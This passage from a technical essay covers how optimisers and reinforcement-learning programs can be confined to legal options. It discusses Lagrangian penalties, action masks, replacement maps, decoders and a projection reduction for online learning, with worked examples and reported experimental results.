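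Huemer prefers a finite weight. If a violation that is certain to occur has weight W, one with probability p has weight p × W, so risks add up in the ordinary way, and a large enough benefit can justify any of them. Pruss (2022), in *another thought on consequentializing*, points out a difficulty with making the weight finite but very large. Suppose an act is wrong even if it saves a million lives. Its penalty must then outweigh a million lives. Now suppose a different act would save ten thousand lives, with a 1% chance that the same kind of prohibition applies to it. The expected penalty outweighs ten thousand lives, so the agent refuses to save them because of a prohibition that probably doesn't apply.

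### Budgets and prices

A designer can also directly limit how much violation to tolerate. Engineers do this with a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), a reinforcement learning problem in which every step has a cost as well as a reward. The cost might be 1 if the step broke a rule and 0 otherwise. Let R(π) be the expected total reward of a policy π, and C(π) its expected total cost. The aim is to maximise R(π) while keeping C(π) at or below a budget d. The legal set consists of whole policies. All of a policy's risky actions count towards the same budget, so the program can't escape the limit by splitting a risk across several actions.

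A common way to solve a CMDP is to turn the budget into a price. The price is a number λ ≥ 0 called a Lagrange multiplier, and the program maximises the Lagrangian

L(π, λ) = R(π) − λ(C(π) − d).

For a fixed λ, the term λd is the same for every policy, so maximising L is ordinary reinforcement learning with each step's reward reduced by λ times its cost. The multiplier is a finite penalty per unit of cost.

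Any policy within the budget has a Lagrangian at least as high as its reward, because C(π) − d is zero or negative. So for every λ, the highest value of the Lagrangian is at least as high as the best reward available within the budget. The lowest of these upper bounds, over all λ, may still be higher than that reward, and the difference is the duality gap. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) proves that the gap is zero for a general class of policies. A program can toss a coin at the start to choose between two policies, which gives it the average of their rewards and the average of their costs. If we plot every policy's reward against its cost, the region is therefore convex, and at each point on its upper edge a straight line with slope λ touches the region without crossing it.

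The theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone can find the best policy. For a neural network, which can represent only some policies, the result holds approximately if the network is flexible enough. The result can also fail when the effects of the program's actions are uncertain. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example in which only the range of a transition probability is known, and the program has to allow for the worst case. The gap in this example is greater than zero, but it disappears if the range shrinks to a single value.

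### A policy that no price picks out

Suppose a program chooses between action a, with reward 1 and cost 1, and action b, with reward 0 and cost 0. Its budget is 0.5. If it chooses a with probability p, its expected reward and expected cost are both p. The best policy within the budget therefore chooses each action half the time and earns 0.5. The Lagrangian is

p − λ(p − 0.5) = p(1 − λ) + 0.5λ.

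If λ is below 1, the program does best by always choosing a, which breaks the budget. If λ is above 1, it does best by always choosing b, which earns nothing. At λ = 1 the Lagrangian is 0.5 whatever p is, so every policy is equally good. The duality gap is zero, because the lowest upper bound equals the 0.5 that the best policy within the budget earns. But no fixed λ makes a maximiser prefer the even mixture to every alternative. On the plot of reward against cost, the upper edge is a straight line from b to a. A line resting on this edge touches all of it if their slopes match, and only one end otherwise.

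*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives an example of a constrained problem in which no weighted combination of rewards can produce the best policy. It proposes making the multiplier part of the state and continuing to update it while the program runs. In the earlier example with actions a and b, suppose the multiplier starts at 0.9, rises by 0.2 after each a and falls by 0.2 after each b. The program chooses a, which raises the multiplier to 1.1, then chooses b, which returns it to 0.9, and the cycle repeats. The average cost is 0.5, as the budget requires, even though the program never randomises.

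Adjusting the penalty weight λ during training also avoids having to know N − M in advance. The training procedure measures violations, raises λ when they exceed the limit and lowers it when they fall below. This still assumes that a higher λ leads to fewer violations. If the program minimised its penalised reward, each increase in λ would make illegal actions more attractive, violations would stay above the limit, and λ would keep rising.

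Some methods combine an infinite penalty with a budget. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) describes one by Sootla and colleagues, in which the state records the remaining budget and the reward becomes −∞ once the budget runs out. The aim is to satisfy the constraint with probability 1. But every policy with any chance of exceeding the budget has an expected reward of −∞, so a slightly risky policy scores the same as a reckless one. The 2026 paper's own method replaces −∞ with a bounded adjustment at each step, equal to the change in a function of the constraint record. When these changes are summed over many steps, all but the first and last values cancel, which makes it possible to bound both the lost reward and the total violation.

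### Hard limits and priced risks in one system

Designers can combine a penalty with a hard limit. Carer and Abdin (2026), in *Chance-Constrained Inspection Viewpoint Sequencing for On-Orbit Servicing via Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trained a program to inspect a satellite in simulation. It chooses among 100 camera positions, each 50 metres from the satellite's centre, to see as much of the surface as possible. Each move has to stay within a fuel limit, and the spacecraft should stay out of a sphere of radius 30 metres around the satellite.

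The fuel limits are hard constraints. Before each move, the system works out which positions the spacecraft can reach with the fuel allowed, and an action mask sets the scores of all other positions to −∞. The softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities proportional to their exponentials. Because the exponential of −∞ is 0, a masked position can't be selected and doesn't affect the relative probabilities of the others. If no position remains, the inspection ends. The mask limits only the planned fuel use, and errors in carrying out the move typically change the actual use by a few per cent.

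A mask based on the planned path can't determine whether the spacecraft will enter the sphere, because navigation and engine errors are random. A spacecraft whose planned path just touches the sphere ends up inside it 62% of the time. Carer and Abdin therefore limit the share of moves that enter the sphere and penalise each entry. A controller adjusts the penalty using the current excess over the limit, the accumulated past excess and how fast the excess is growing. The limit was 2%, and the untrained program entered the sphere on about one move in three. The penalty rose to about 0.45 before settling near 0.38, and the entry rate fell below 2% after about 100,000 of the 300,000 training steps. The program entered the sphere thousands of times while learning to stay within the limit, which is acceptable in a simulation.

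In tests, Carer and Abdin compared the trained programs with a planner that treats the sphere as 5 metres wider. Coverage is the share of the visible surface that the spacecraft saw.

| Method | Coverage | Moves that enter the sphere | Fuel used (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice with the mask only | 70.3% | 33.3% | 18.0 |
| Planner with a 5-metre margin | 98.2% | 1.14% | 9.2 |
| Trained with a 2% budget | 98.7% | 0.47% | 11.5 |
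| Trained with a 5% budget | 98.5% | 1.90% | 13.0 |
| Trained with a 20% budget | 98.3% | 13.3% | 15.4 |

The mask did nothing to keep the spacecraft out of the sphere, while the penalty kept every trained program within its budget. Carer and Abdin emphasise that the program with a 2% budget entered the sphere less than half as often as the planner with the margin. But the program with a 5% budget entered it more often than that planner, and all the trained programs used more fuel. The tests also covered only one satellite, and the spacecraft could see most of it from about ten positions.

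The budget applies to the average move, but risk accumulates over an inspection. With a 2% budget, an inspection took about 25 moves, so a rate of 0.47% per move means roughly one entry in every nine inspections. A program that used its whole budget would enter the sphere about once in every two inspections. To limit the risk of an entire inspection, the designer would have to set the budget per inspection.

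## Why an optimiser does not determine its own restriction

Filtering and forbidden payoffs both run the optimiser on all the options, so illegal ones can still affect the choice. Domain restriction avoids this by running the optimiser only on the legal options.

To confine an optimiser to the set L of legal options, we need a second optimiser, ψ_L: (L → R) → P(L), which takes a task on L and returns legal options. The confined optimiser is then ψ′(u) = ψ_L(u|L), where u|L is the task u without the payoffs of illegal options. Every choice is legal because ψ_L can return only members of L, and the payoffs of illegal options have no effect because ψ_L never receives them. For argmax, ψ_L returns the best options in L, but for other optimisers ψ_L is much harder to specify.

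### Attempts at Nardo's exercise

Exercise 6 in *Game Theory without Argmax [Part 1]* is to define constrained optimisation for an optimiser with no forbidden payoff. One reader proposed giving all the illegal options the same payoff r and running ψ, for each r in R. We then keep the result closest to L, for example the one with the most legal options.

Another reader replied with the professor example. If Charlie is given 4, the professor accepts only Alice, which is the right answer. But if Charlie is given 0, 1, 2 or 3, the professor accepts both Alice and Bob, and the procedure keeps that result because it matches L exactly. The procedure favours results with many legal options, but a selective optimiser is supposed to reject many of them.

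We could instead give each illegal option a different payoff. A third reader argued that this can't always work either, citing cases where X is infinite while L and R are finite. It can also fail when X is small and finite. One of Nardo's optimisers finds the most common payoff and accepts every option that has it. Suppose ten students each pass or fail an exam, and only three of them are eligible. Whatever grades we give the other seven, at least five of the ten students share the most common grade. At most three of them are eligible, so the optimiser accepts at least two ineligible students.

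Deleting an optimiser's illegal choices can give the wrong answer, even under assumptions that guarantee a legal choice remains. Suppose the optimiser is consequentialist, so it treats options with equal payoffs alike, and every payoff that an illegal option offers is also available from a legal one. If the optimiser accepts an illegal option, it also accepts a legal one with the same payoff, so deleting the illegal choices doesn't empty the result. But the remaining choices can still be wrong. For example, suppose students pass if they score above the mean. If three eligible students score 5, 2 and 0, their mean is about 2.3 and only the first should pass. Including an ineligible student who scored 0 lowers the mean to 1.75, so the student with 2 passes as well.

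The reader also considered symmetry, but couldn't find a useful way to define it for an optimiser. An optimiser could be called symmetric if, when two options swap payoffs, they also swap places in the choice. Argmax and better-than-average are symmetric in this sense, but a satisficer is not, because it treats its anchor differently from the other options. But this symmetry only compares tasks on the same set X, so we can't use it to infer anything about tasks on L.

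Both readers who attempted the exercise concluded that the problem is the optimiser's type, (X → R) → P(X). The option set X is part of the type, so ψ can't take a task on L as input, just as a function of three numbers can't take only two. The first reader saw how to restrict the better-than-average optimiser, by taking the mean over L, but not how to restrict an arbitrary ψ. Nobody in the discussion found a general solution, and *Game Theory without Argmax [Part 2]* moves on to games between optimisers without returning to the exercise.

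### Two rules that agree on three options

There is no general solution. Suppose one professor accepts any student who scores at least the mean, and another accepts any student who earned at least a third of the class's total points. In a class of three, the mean is a third of the total, so the two professors accept the same students whatever the scores are, and on X they are the same optimiser ψ.

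If we remove Charlie, the two professors disagree. Alice and Bob have 9 points between them. The first professor now requires 4.5 and accepts only Alice, while the second requires 3 and accepts both.

Suppose somebody has a rule F that takes ψ and L and is supposed to return the right ψ_L for any optimiser.

1. Both professors have the same ψ and the same L, so F returns the same ψ_L for both.
2. When Alice has 5 and Bob has 4, the right answer is Alice for the first professor, and Alice or Bob for the second.
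3. F is therefore wrong about at least one of them.

Testing ψ more thoroughly doesn't help, because the two professors would look identical even if F used what ψ does on every possible task on X. Filtering is one such rule. When Charlie has 0, it returns Alice and Bob, which is right only for the second professor. When Charlie has 6, it returns just Alice, which is right only for the first.

A cautious designer might accept only the options that both rules allow, which here means Alice, but sometimes the rules have no option in common. Suppose one diner always orders the second most expensive wine and another always orders the second cheapest. They order the same bottle from any list of three with different prices. If the most expensive bottle becomes unavailable, the first diner switches to the cheapest, while the second orders the same bottle as before.

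We can't always choose between rules by picking the more natural one, because often neither is. "At least the mean" seems more natural than "at least a third of the total", which would accept nobody in a class of four students with equal scores. But a program that shortlists ten plans out of 100 might be choosing the best ten or the best 10%, and neither rule is more natural. If a new law forbids 50 of the plans, the first rule still gives a shortlist of ten, while the second gives a shortlist of five. The designer may know which rule was intended, but the program's choices from the full set of 100 don't show it.

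ψ alone doesn't rule out any ψ_L. With scores from 0 to 5, there are 36 possible tasks on Alice and Bob, and an optimiser can respond to each with any of four sets: nobody, Alice, Bob or both. There are therefore 4³⁶, or about 5 × 10²¹, possible optimisers on L. Any of them could belong to a professor who behaves exactly like ψ when all three students are available.

### Optimisers that look only at attainable payoffs

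One restriction stands out for optimisers that are context-independent, meaning that the payoffs they accept depend only on which payoffs are attainable. Hedges and colleagues prove that, when there are at least as many options as payoffs, such an optimiser always collects the attainable payoffs into a set and then applies a fixed function f to pick the acceptable ones. For argmax, f picks the highest payoff in the set.

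Since f takes only payoffs as input, we can apply it to u(L), the set of payoffs of the legal options. The restricted optimiser accepts a legal option x when u(x) is in f(u(L)). We can also find f(u(L)) by running ψ on a task on X whose set of payoffs is exactly u(L). Such a task always exists, because X has at least as many options as L.

This result doesn't apply to the two professors, whose choices depend on how many students have each score, or to the diners, whose choices depend on how many bottles have each price. Even for a context-independent optimiser, we have to assume that it keeps using the same f when options are removed. A program that maximises when it has three or more options and minimises when it has two would be indistinguishable from a maximiser on a set X of three options. This method also requires the designer to know that the optimiser is context-independent, so it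 isn't agnostic.

### Carrying an optimiser along a map

The mathematics of selection functions includes a way to move an optimiser from one option set to another. Given a map f: X → Y, which sends each option in X to an option in Y, it turns an optimiser ψ on X into an optimiser on Y:

u ↦ f(ψ(u∘f)).

Here u is a task on Y, and the calculation has three steps.

1. Give each option x in X the payoff of f(x). This produces the task u∘f on X.
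2. Run ψ on this task.
3. Replace each option x that ψ accepts with f(x).

*Finding optimal strategies in sequential games with the novel selection monad* (2021) gives this rule as a line of code and credits it to Martín Escardó and Paulo Oliva. That version returns a single option. *Backward Induction for Repeated Games* (Hedges, 2018) gives a more general version that also covers optimisers that return sets.

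For example, suppose a professor who normally chooses a student has to choose a team. The Red team has three members, and Blue and Green have one each. Red scores 5, Blue 3 and Green 0. Each student gets their team's score, so the five scores are 5, 5, 5, 3 and 0, with a mean of 3.6. The professor who accepts better-than-average students accepts the three Red students, and the map from students to teams takes all three to the Red team.

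The new optimiser counts each team once per member, so it isn't quite the old rule applied to teams. The mean of the three team scores is about 2.7, so a professor who averaged over teams would accept Blue as well. Argmax doesn't have this problem, because carrying it from students to teams gives argmax on teams if every team has at least one member.

The inclusion map from L to X sends each legal option to itself. Given an optimiser ψ_L on L, the rule uses this map to produce an optimiser on X, u ↦ ψ_L(u|L), which is the confined optimiser we want. But the rule can't use the inclusion to produce ψ_L from ψ, because that would require a map from X to L.

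To get from X to L, we need to know what payoffs to give illegal options and which legal option to return if ψ accepts an illegal one. A task on L has no payoffs for illegal options, so we have to supply some before we can run ψ. Forbidden payoffs and penalties do this. Filtering uses the payoffs that illegal options already have and deletes the illegal choices without replacing them.

Changing the payoffs is easier than changing the options. Hedges notes that, given a function g: S → R, we can use an optimiser for payoffs in R on payoffs in S by applying g first. For example, a traveller who picks the cheapest flight can handle payoffs that list both price and number of stops by ignoring the stops. We can do this without knowing how the traveller chooses. Removing a flight is different because it changes the set of options.

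### The same problem in game theory

A fixed option set also limits the games this theory can describe. Hedges (2016) explains in *Towards compositional game theory* that the moves available to a player in the theory's sequential games can't depend on earlier moves. This excludes the market entry game, in which an established firm chooses a response only if a rival enters its market. According to Hedges, type-based approaches generally have difficulty with such games. Chess is also excluded, because each move changes which moves are legal next.

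Adding options also causes problems. Game theorists often let players choose at random, so the options become probability distributions over the original ones. A maximiser then maximises its expected payoff, but Hedges writes that it is unclear what the probabilistic version of other optimisers should be, and that there is no known way to define equilibria in random choices for arbitrary optimisers.

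In this case there is a map in the right direction, which sends each option to the distribution that always picks it. But an optimiser carried along this map never chooses at random. In matching pennies, two maximisers who can toss coins have an equilibrium in which each plays heads half the time. Two maximisers carried along the map would still have no equilibrium, because each always picks heads or always picks tails. So even when the rule gives an optimiser on the new set, it may not be the one we wanted.

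### A satisficer whose anchor is illegal

If a satisficer's anchor s is legal, we can restrict the satisficer to L by keeping its anchor. If s is illegal, a task on L does not define u(s), the payoff that other options have to match, so the restriction is undefined.

Suppose a program sets rents and its anchor is last year's rent of 2,200 euros. A new cap makes any rent above 2,000 euros illegal. If higher rents have higher payoffs, the designer could respond in several ways.

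- **Use the rent from two years ago, 1,800 euros, as the new anchor.** The program then accepts any rent from 1,800 to 2,000.
- **Use the cap as the new anchor.** The program then accepts only 2,000, so it behaves like a maximiser.
- **Remove the anchor without replacing it.** The program then accepts any legal rent, because it has no standard left to apply.

All three programs behaved identically before the cap, so we can't use their earlier choices to decide which one is right. The designer may have built a satisficer precisely to avoid the second response. The third follows from the general rule for sets of anchors, because every option qualifies when the set is empty. If the anchor was a human-approved plan that is now illegal, somebody has to approve another one.

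A similar problem can affect the better-than-average optimiser. In *Game Theory without Argmax [Part 1]*, this optimiser has a distribution over the options that determines how much each counts towards the average. A satisficer is the special case in which the anchor has all the weight. The obvious way to restrict the distribution is to remove the illegal options and scale up the remaining weights until they add up to 1. For three students with equal weights, this gives Alice and Bob half each. But if all the weight is on an illegal anchor, the remaining weights are all zero and can't be scaled to add up to 1. If 99% of the weight is on illegal options, we can scale up the remaining 1%, but the new standard depends on weights that hardly mattered before.

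### What the designer has to add

An optimiser family, a rule that provides an optimiser for every option set, is one way to supply the missing information. "Accept any option at or above the mean of the available options" defines a family, and so does "accept the best ten". For a satisficer, the family must also specify which anchor to use when the original one is unavailable.

A program's code often contains this information. The argmax program in Hedges's paper takes the list of all options from their data type and compares every payoff with every other. If we give it a data type with fewer options, the same code finds the best of those. Similarly, the code for the two professors would show that one divides the total by the number of students and the other always divides by three. Somebody who can read the code may therefore be able to work out ψ_L, which they couldn't do just by running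 the program on X.

The alternative is a map from X onto L that assigns a legal substitute to each illegal option. Each illegal option gets its substitute's payoff, and if the optimiser picks an illegal option, the substitute replaces it. This supplies both missing pieces, so we can turn ψ into an optimiser on L without knowing how it chooses, but somebody still has to choose the substitutes.

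## Mapping every choice onto a legal one

A replacement map is a function r: X → L that leaves each legal option alone and sends each illegal option to a legal substitute. Because it runs from X to L, we can use it to turn an optimiser ψ on all the options into an optimiser on the legal ones. For a task v on L, the new optimiser is

ψ_L(v) = r(ψ(v∘r)).

1. Give each legal option its own payoff and each illegal option the payoff of its substitute. This produces v∘r, a task on all of X.
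2. Run ψ on v∘r.
3. Replace any illegal option that ψ accepts with its substitute.

For example, suppose Charlie is ineligible and his substitute is Alice, who scored 5. The professor sees a 5 next to Charlie's name, and if the professor picks Charlie, the place goes to Alice.

This works for any optimiser, because ψ is defined for every task on X, including v∘r. Every choice is legal because r returns only legal options. The illegal options' own payoffs don't affect the result. The result is empty only if ψ returns nothing for v∘r. If every option is legal, r changes nothing and ψ_L equals ψ.

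The construction also works for optimisers that have no forbidden payoff. A professor who always picks Charlie now always picks Alice. The optimiser that accepts every option with the most common payoff may still accept ineligible students, but the construction then replaces each of them with an eligible one.

For argmax, this gives the same result as running argmax on the legal options alone. Under v∘r, every option has the payoff of some legal option, so the highest payoff is that of the best legal options. Argmax accepts those options and any illegal options that have one of them as a substitute, and step 3 leaves only the best legal options. The same holds for every context-independent optimiser, since the payoffs under v∘r are exactly those of the legal options.

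### The choice of substitutes

For other optimisers, the result can depend on r. Suppose Alice, Bob and Dana are eligible and scored 5, 3 and 0, but Charlie is ineligible. The mean of the three eligible scores is about 2.7, so the better-than-average professor should accept Alice and Bob. If Alice is Charlie's substitute, the four scores are 5, 5, 3 and 0. Their mean is 3.25, and the professor accepts only Alice. If Dana is the substitute, the mean is 2 and the professor accepts both Alice and Bob.

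The construction can therefore be applied to any optimiser, but its result depends on r. Each eligible student counts once, plus once for every ineligible student they replace. With three or more legal options, this optimiser matches its restriction to L on every task only if each legal option replaces the same number of illegal ones. That is impossible with three eligible students and one ineligible one.

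With two legal options the weights don't matter, because the higher of two different scores is above any weighted average of them. If only Alice, with 5 points, and Bob, with 4, are eligible, the professor picks Alice whoever replaces Charlie. A professor who requires a third of the class's points also picks only Alice, but should accept both. A replacement map gives one answer for ψ, which may not be the one the designer intended.

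The effect can be large when many options are illegal. Suppose a program can set any rent from 1,000 to 3,000 euros in steps of 100, the payoff is the rent, and a cap makes everything above 2,000 illegal. That leaves 11 legal rents and 10 illegal ones. The designer could map each illegal rent to the nearest legal one, which is always 2,000, or to a default, such as the lowest rent. The designer could also fold the range at the cap, so that 2,100 becomes 1,900, 2,200 becomes 1,800 and so on, until 3,000 becomes 1,000.

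| Optimiser | Legal rents alone | Nearest legal rent | Default of 1,000 | Folded at the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argmax | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Better-than-average | 1,500–2,000 | 1,800–2,000 | 1,300–2,000 | 1,500–2,000 |
| Quantiliser (q = 1/2, μ uniform) | 1,500–2,000 | 2,000 | 1,000–2,000 | 1,500–2,000 |
| Satisficer with 2,200 as anchor | Undefined | 2,000 | 1,000–2,000 | 1,800–2,000 |

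Using the nearest legal rent turns the quantiliser into a maximiser. The rent of 2,000 now stands for 11 of the 21 equally likely options, which is more than half the probability, so the quantiliser always picks it. A designer who chose a quantiliser to avoid maximisation would lose that benefit, and a legality check would not detect the problem. Replacing illegal rents with the default of 1,000 makes the quantiliser completely unselective. Folding gives the right answers here because it spreads the illegal rents almost evenly over the legal ones, but it would not if the illegal range were much shorter.

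A random substitute doesn't solve the problem either. If the designer draws one for each illegal option in advance, some legal options will usually replace more illegal ones than others. The designer could instead draw a new substitute each time, so that choosing Charlie starts a lottery among Alice, Bob and Dana. If Charlie's score is the average of theirs, 8/3, the mean of all four scores is also 8/3, as it should be. But Charlie then reaches the mean, so the professor may choose him, and the lottery may give the place to Dana, who scored 0.

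Engineers use several of these methods in reinforcement learning with continuous actions, such as steering angles, where there is no list of actions to mask. Theile, Dirnberger and colleagues (2024), in *Action Mapping for Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Environments with Constraints*, describe three:

- **Replacement** substitutes a predefined legal action, such as doing nothing. The default has to be legal in every state. Stopping may suit a warehouse robot but not an aircraft.
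- **Projection** substitutes the nearest legal action. This requires a measure of distance, which the task doesn't supply. The nearest legal rent is obvious, but there may be no obvious nearest legal version of a forbidden email. Projection can also remove gradient information that a trained agent needs.
- **Resampling** draws actions until one is legal. This is a form of filtering, because it leaves the odds between legal actions unchanged and never ends if the program has no chance of drawing one.

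### Searching a more convenient space

The rule for carrying an optimiser along a map works for any starting set, not only X. We can choose any set Z and a map d: Z → L, run an optimiser on Z and apply d to its choices. Researchers in evolutionary computation call such a map a decoder. Their algorithms keep a population of candidate solutions, combine and randomly alter the better ones, and repeat. If Z is a simple shape such as a cube, every alteration that stays within it decodes to a legal solution.

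For example, suppose we want to pack the most valuable set of items without exceeding a weight limit. Each element of Z is an ordering of the items, and the decoder goes through them in that order, taking each item that still fits. Every ordering produces a legal packing, so the search algorithm can ignore the weight limit.

Koziel and Michalewicz (1999), in *Evolutionary Algorithms, Homomorphous Mappings, and Constrained Parameter Optimization*, extended decoders from discrete problems to continuous ones. They list five conditions for a good decoder:

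1. Every legal solution has at least one encoding.
2. Every encoding gives a legal solution.
3. All legal solutions have the same number of encodings.
4. Decoding is fast.
5. Small changes to an encoding cause only small changes to the solution.

The better-than-average professor needed the third condition, because it gives every legal option equal weight. Koziel and Michalewicz report an objection from a colleague, Davis, that this condition is too strong, because a decoder that can represent the best solution but not some poor ones may be an advantage. That is true for a maximiser, but if an optimiser compares options with the average, removing poor solutions raises the average they are compared with.

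The decoder maps a cube onto the legal set, using a reference point p inside that set. For each point in the cube, it measures the direction from the cube's centre and the fraction of the distance to the cube's surface. It then moves from p in the corresponding direction, covering the same fraction of the distance to the edge of the legal set. It finds that edge by binary search, repeatedly halving the interval that contains it.

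In one dimension, suppose the legal set is the interval from 0 to 10 and the cube is the interval from −1 to 1. If p is 5, the decoder stretches the cube evenly onto the legal set. If p is 1, it maps half of the cube to the numbers from 0 to 1 and the other half to those from 1 to 10. Suppose the payoff of a number is the number itself. An optimiser that accepts any payoff at or above the average over the cube would require at least 5 when p is 5, but only 3 when p is 1.

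A line from p may leave a non-convex legal set and re-enter it. In that case, the decoder removes the illegal gaps and joins the legal stretches end to end. This keeps every solution legal but violates the fifth condition, because a small step in the cube may jump over a gap.

Koziel and Michalewicz tested the decoder with a standard evolutionary algorithm on eleven problems and got satisfactory results on ten. The exception had three equations as constraints, which leave a very thin legal region even when the designer allows a small error. On another problem, the algorithm found a solution better than the supposed optimum, which led them to discover a misprinted coefficient in earlier papers. With the coefficient corrected, the algorithm came within about 1 of the true optimum of −30,665.5.

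Legal solutions were not always good. On problem G10, where the lowest possible value is about 7,049, the average result of 20 runs was 9,142. Constraints roughly doubled the computing time on the standard problems. When the legal set consisted of 125 separate spheres, the algorithm still found the optimum but took 21.5 times as long as without constraints. With 729 spheres, it took 103 times as long.

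The reference point also affects what the same algorithm finds, even when the legal set and the objective stay the same. In a follow-up paper, *A Decoder-based Evolutionary Algorithm for Constrained Parameter Optimization Problems*, Koziel and Michalewicz moved the reference point to the best solution in the current population three times during each run. The average result on G10 improved from 8,592 to 7,465, and the worst of ten runs improved from 11,511 to 8,229. On two other problems, a fixed reference point worked best.

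### Learning the map from examples

Writing a decoder by hand requires a good description of the legal set. A neural network can instead learn a decoder from examples. In *COIL*, Bentley, Lim and colleagues (2022) trained a variational autoencoder on 5,000 legal solutions. Its encoder network turns each solution into a point in a latent space, and its decoder network turns points in that space back into solutions. The team then ran a genetic algorithm, a common kind of evolutionary algorithm, in the latent space.

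The objective was to minimise the sum of the squares of up to ten variables. One constraint required the variables to average at least 45, and another required each to exceed the previous one by 8 to 10. With one variable and the first constraint, every latent value decoded to a number between 45 and 50. With the autoencoder, the genetic algorithm satisfied the first constraint almost perfectly and the second perfectly, but it gave poor results without it.

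This comparison favours COIL. Both searches ran for 50 generations with a population of 20, but COIL also had the 5,000 legal solutions. Bentley and colleagues generated those for the second constraint by writing a special program that built the right gaps into each sequence. They suggest that COIL is most useful when the constraints stay fixed and the objective changes often, because one trained decoder can then serve many searches. The quality of the autoencoder also varied between training runs, so they trained ten and kept the best.

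Action mapping, which Theile and colleagues develop for reinforcement learning, also separates legality from the objective. It starts with a feasibility model, which tests whether an action is legal in a given state and whether the program can still stay within the rules afterwards. One network, the feasibility policy, takes a state and a latent value z and produces an action. Training pushes it towards producing every legal action with equal probability when z is random. A second network, the objective policy, then learns which z to choose in each state to earn the most reward.

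The equal-probability target is the continuous version of Koziel and Michalewicz's third condition. If the feasibility policy is perfect, every value of z is permitted, so optimising the objective policy is an unconstrained problem. Theile and colleagues tested the method on a robot arm that had to avoid obstacles, using a perfect feasibility model, and on a path-planning problem, using an approximate one. The method outperformed projection and methods based on Lagrange multipliers, especially with the approximate model. Theile and colleagues don't claim that it guarantees legality, since the learned map can still produce illegal actions.

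*Improving Feasibility via Fast Autoencoder-Based Projections* (Chzhen and Donti, ICLR 2026) describes FAB, a method for correcting an answer that a network has already proposed. FAB encodes the answer as a point in a latent space, moves the point into a ball if it lies outside, and decodes the result. Moving a point into a ball takes one short calculation, whereas finding the nearest point of a complicated legal set can be slow.

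In the first phase of training, the autoencoder learns to reproduce legal answers. In the second, it learns to place legal answers inside the ball and illegal ones outside, while a third network, the discriminator, learns to tell the two apart. The decoder also learns to turn points in the ball into answers that the discriminator rates as legal. Another term in the training objective encourages the decoder to cover the legal set evenly.

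In one of the test problems, the legal set was two separate crescents. The table gives the time per answer and the share of legal answers for three kinds of objective.

| Method | Quadratic | Linear | Distance | Time (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained with a penalty | 91.1% | 80.0% | 40.7% | 0.1–0.2 |
| FAB | 96.8% | 83.5% | 88.3% | 0.4–0.6 |
| FAB without the discriminator | 75.1% | 54.4% | 13.6% | 0.6–0.7 |
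| FAB with two decoder networks | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.5–0.6 |
| FSNet, which corrects answers step by step | 98.7% | 98.3% | 99.3% | 3.4–4.4 |

The second decoder network made every tested answer legal, but the answers were further from the optimum. On the quadratic problems, the average gap rose from 0.85 to 1.31. These were also two-dimensional problems. The test results don't guarantee that every future answer will be legal.

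The results in reinforcement learning were less impressive. Chzhen and Donti added FAB to PPO, a standard training algorithm, in a simulation where a robot has to reach a series of goals without entering hazard zones. It averaged 24 violations per episode of 1,000 steps, compared with 167 for PPO alone and 54 for PPO with a Lagrange multiplier. But its average reward was −1.1, compared with 13.3 for PPO alone and 2.2 with the multiplier, so the robot was safer but had almost no success at the task. FAB also isn't strictly a replacement map, because the autoencoder reproduces legal actions only approximately, so it can change an action that was already legal.

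### Turning an unconstrained learner into a constrained one

Many learners improve in small steps, using the slope of the payoff at their current point. Replacing each illegal option with a legal one makes the payoff flat wherever a range of illegal options has the same substitute. If the learner proposes a rent of 2,300 and the nearest legal rent is 2,000, a small change to the proposal has no effect on the result, even if 1,900 would be better.

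Cutkosky and Orabona (2018), in *Black-Box Reductions for Parameter-free Online Learning in Banach Spaces*, avoid this in online convex learning. In each of T rounds, a learner picks a point w_t, then observes a loss function ℓ_t and suffers the loss ℓ_t(w_t). An adversary may choose the loss functions. The learner's regret against a fixed point w* is its extra loss compared with choosing w* every time:

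R_T(w*) = Σ (ℓ_t(w_t) − ℓ_t(w*)), summed over t = 1, …, T.

If the regret grows more slowly than T, the average regret per round falls towards zero.

Suppose a learner A chooses points from a large convex set V, with regret at most R_A(w*) against any point w* in V. The legal set L is a closed, convex subset of V. Let S(x) be the distance from x to L, and let ⟨g, x⟩ be the inner product of g and x. Each round has four steps.

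1. Get a point z_t in V from A.
2. Play w_t, the point of L nearest to z_t, and receive g_t, the slope of the loss at w_t. (If the loss has a kink there, g_t can be the slope of any line that touches it at w_t and never rises above it. Such a slope is a subgradient.)
3. Form the altered loss ℓ̃_t(x) = ½(⟨g_t, x⟩ + ‖g_t‖ S(x)).
4. Send A a subgradient of ℓ̃_t at z_t.

The theorem states that, for every w* in L,

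R_T(w*) ≤ Σ ⟨g_t, w_t − w*⟩ ≤ 2R_A(w*).

The slopes A receives are also never steeper than the original slopes g_t, so a guarantee that assumes a limit on steepness still applies. If A's regret is at most 10√T, the constrained learner's is at most 20√T. Over 10,000 rounds, the bound on average regret per round is 0.2 instead of 0.1, and this bound still falls towards zero as T grows.

In the rent example, A has proposed 2,300 and the algorithm plays 2,000. If the loss falls by 1 for each extra euro of rent, the slope is −1. The penalty for distance adds 1, so the altered slope is ½(−1 + 1) = 0 and does not push A higher. If the loss rises by 1 per euro, the altered slope is ½(1 + 1) = 1, which pushes A back towards the legal rents. Without the penalty, A would keep raising its proposal for as long as the slope was negative. If the market then changed, A might need many rounds to return below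 the cap.

The proof is short.

1. Because w* is legal, S(w*) = 0, so 2ℓ̃_t(w*) = ⟨g_t, w*⟩.
2. The distance from z_t to L is ‖w_t − z_t‖, so 2ℓ̃_t(z_t) = ⟨g_t, z_t⟩ + ‖g_t‖ ‖w_t − z_t‖. This is at least ⟨g_t, w_t⟩, because moving from z_t to w_t can't raise the linear loss by more than its steepness times the distance.
3. Subtracting gives ⟨g_t, w_t − w*⟩ ≤ 2(ℓ̃_t(z_t) − ℓ̃_t(w*)).
4. Summing over all rounds gives at most twice A's regret on the altered losses, which is at most 2R_A(w*).

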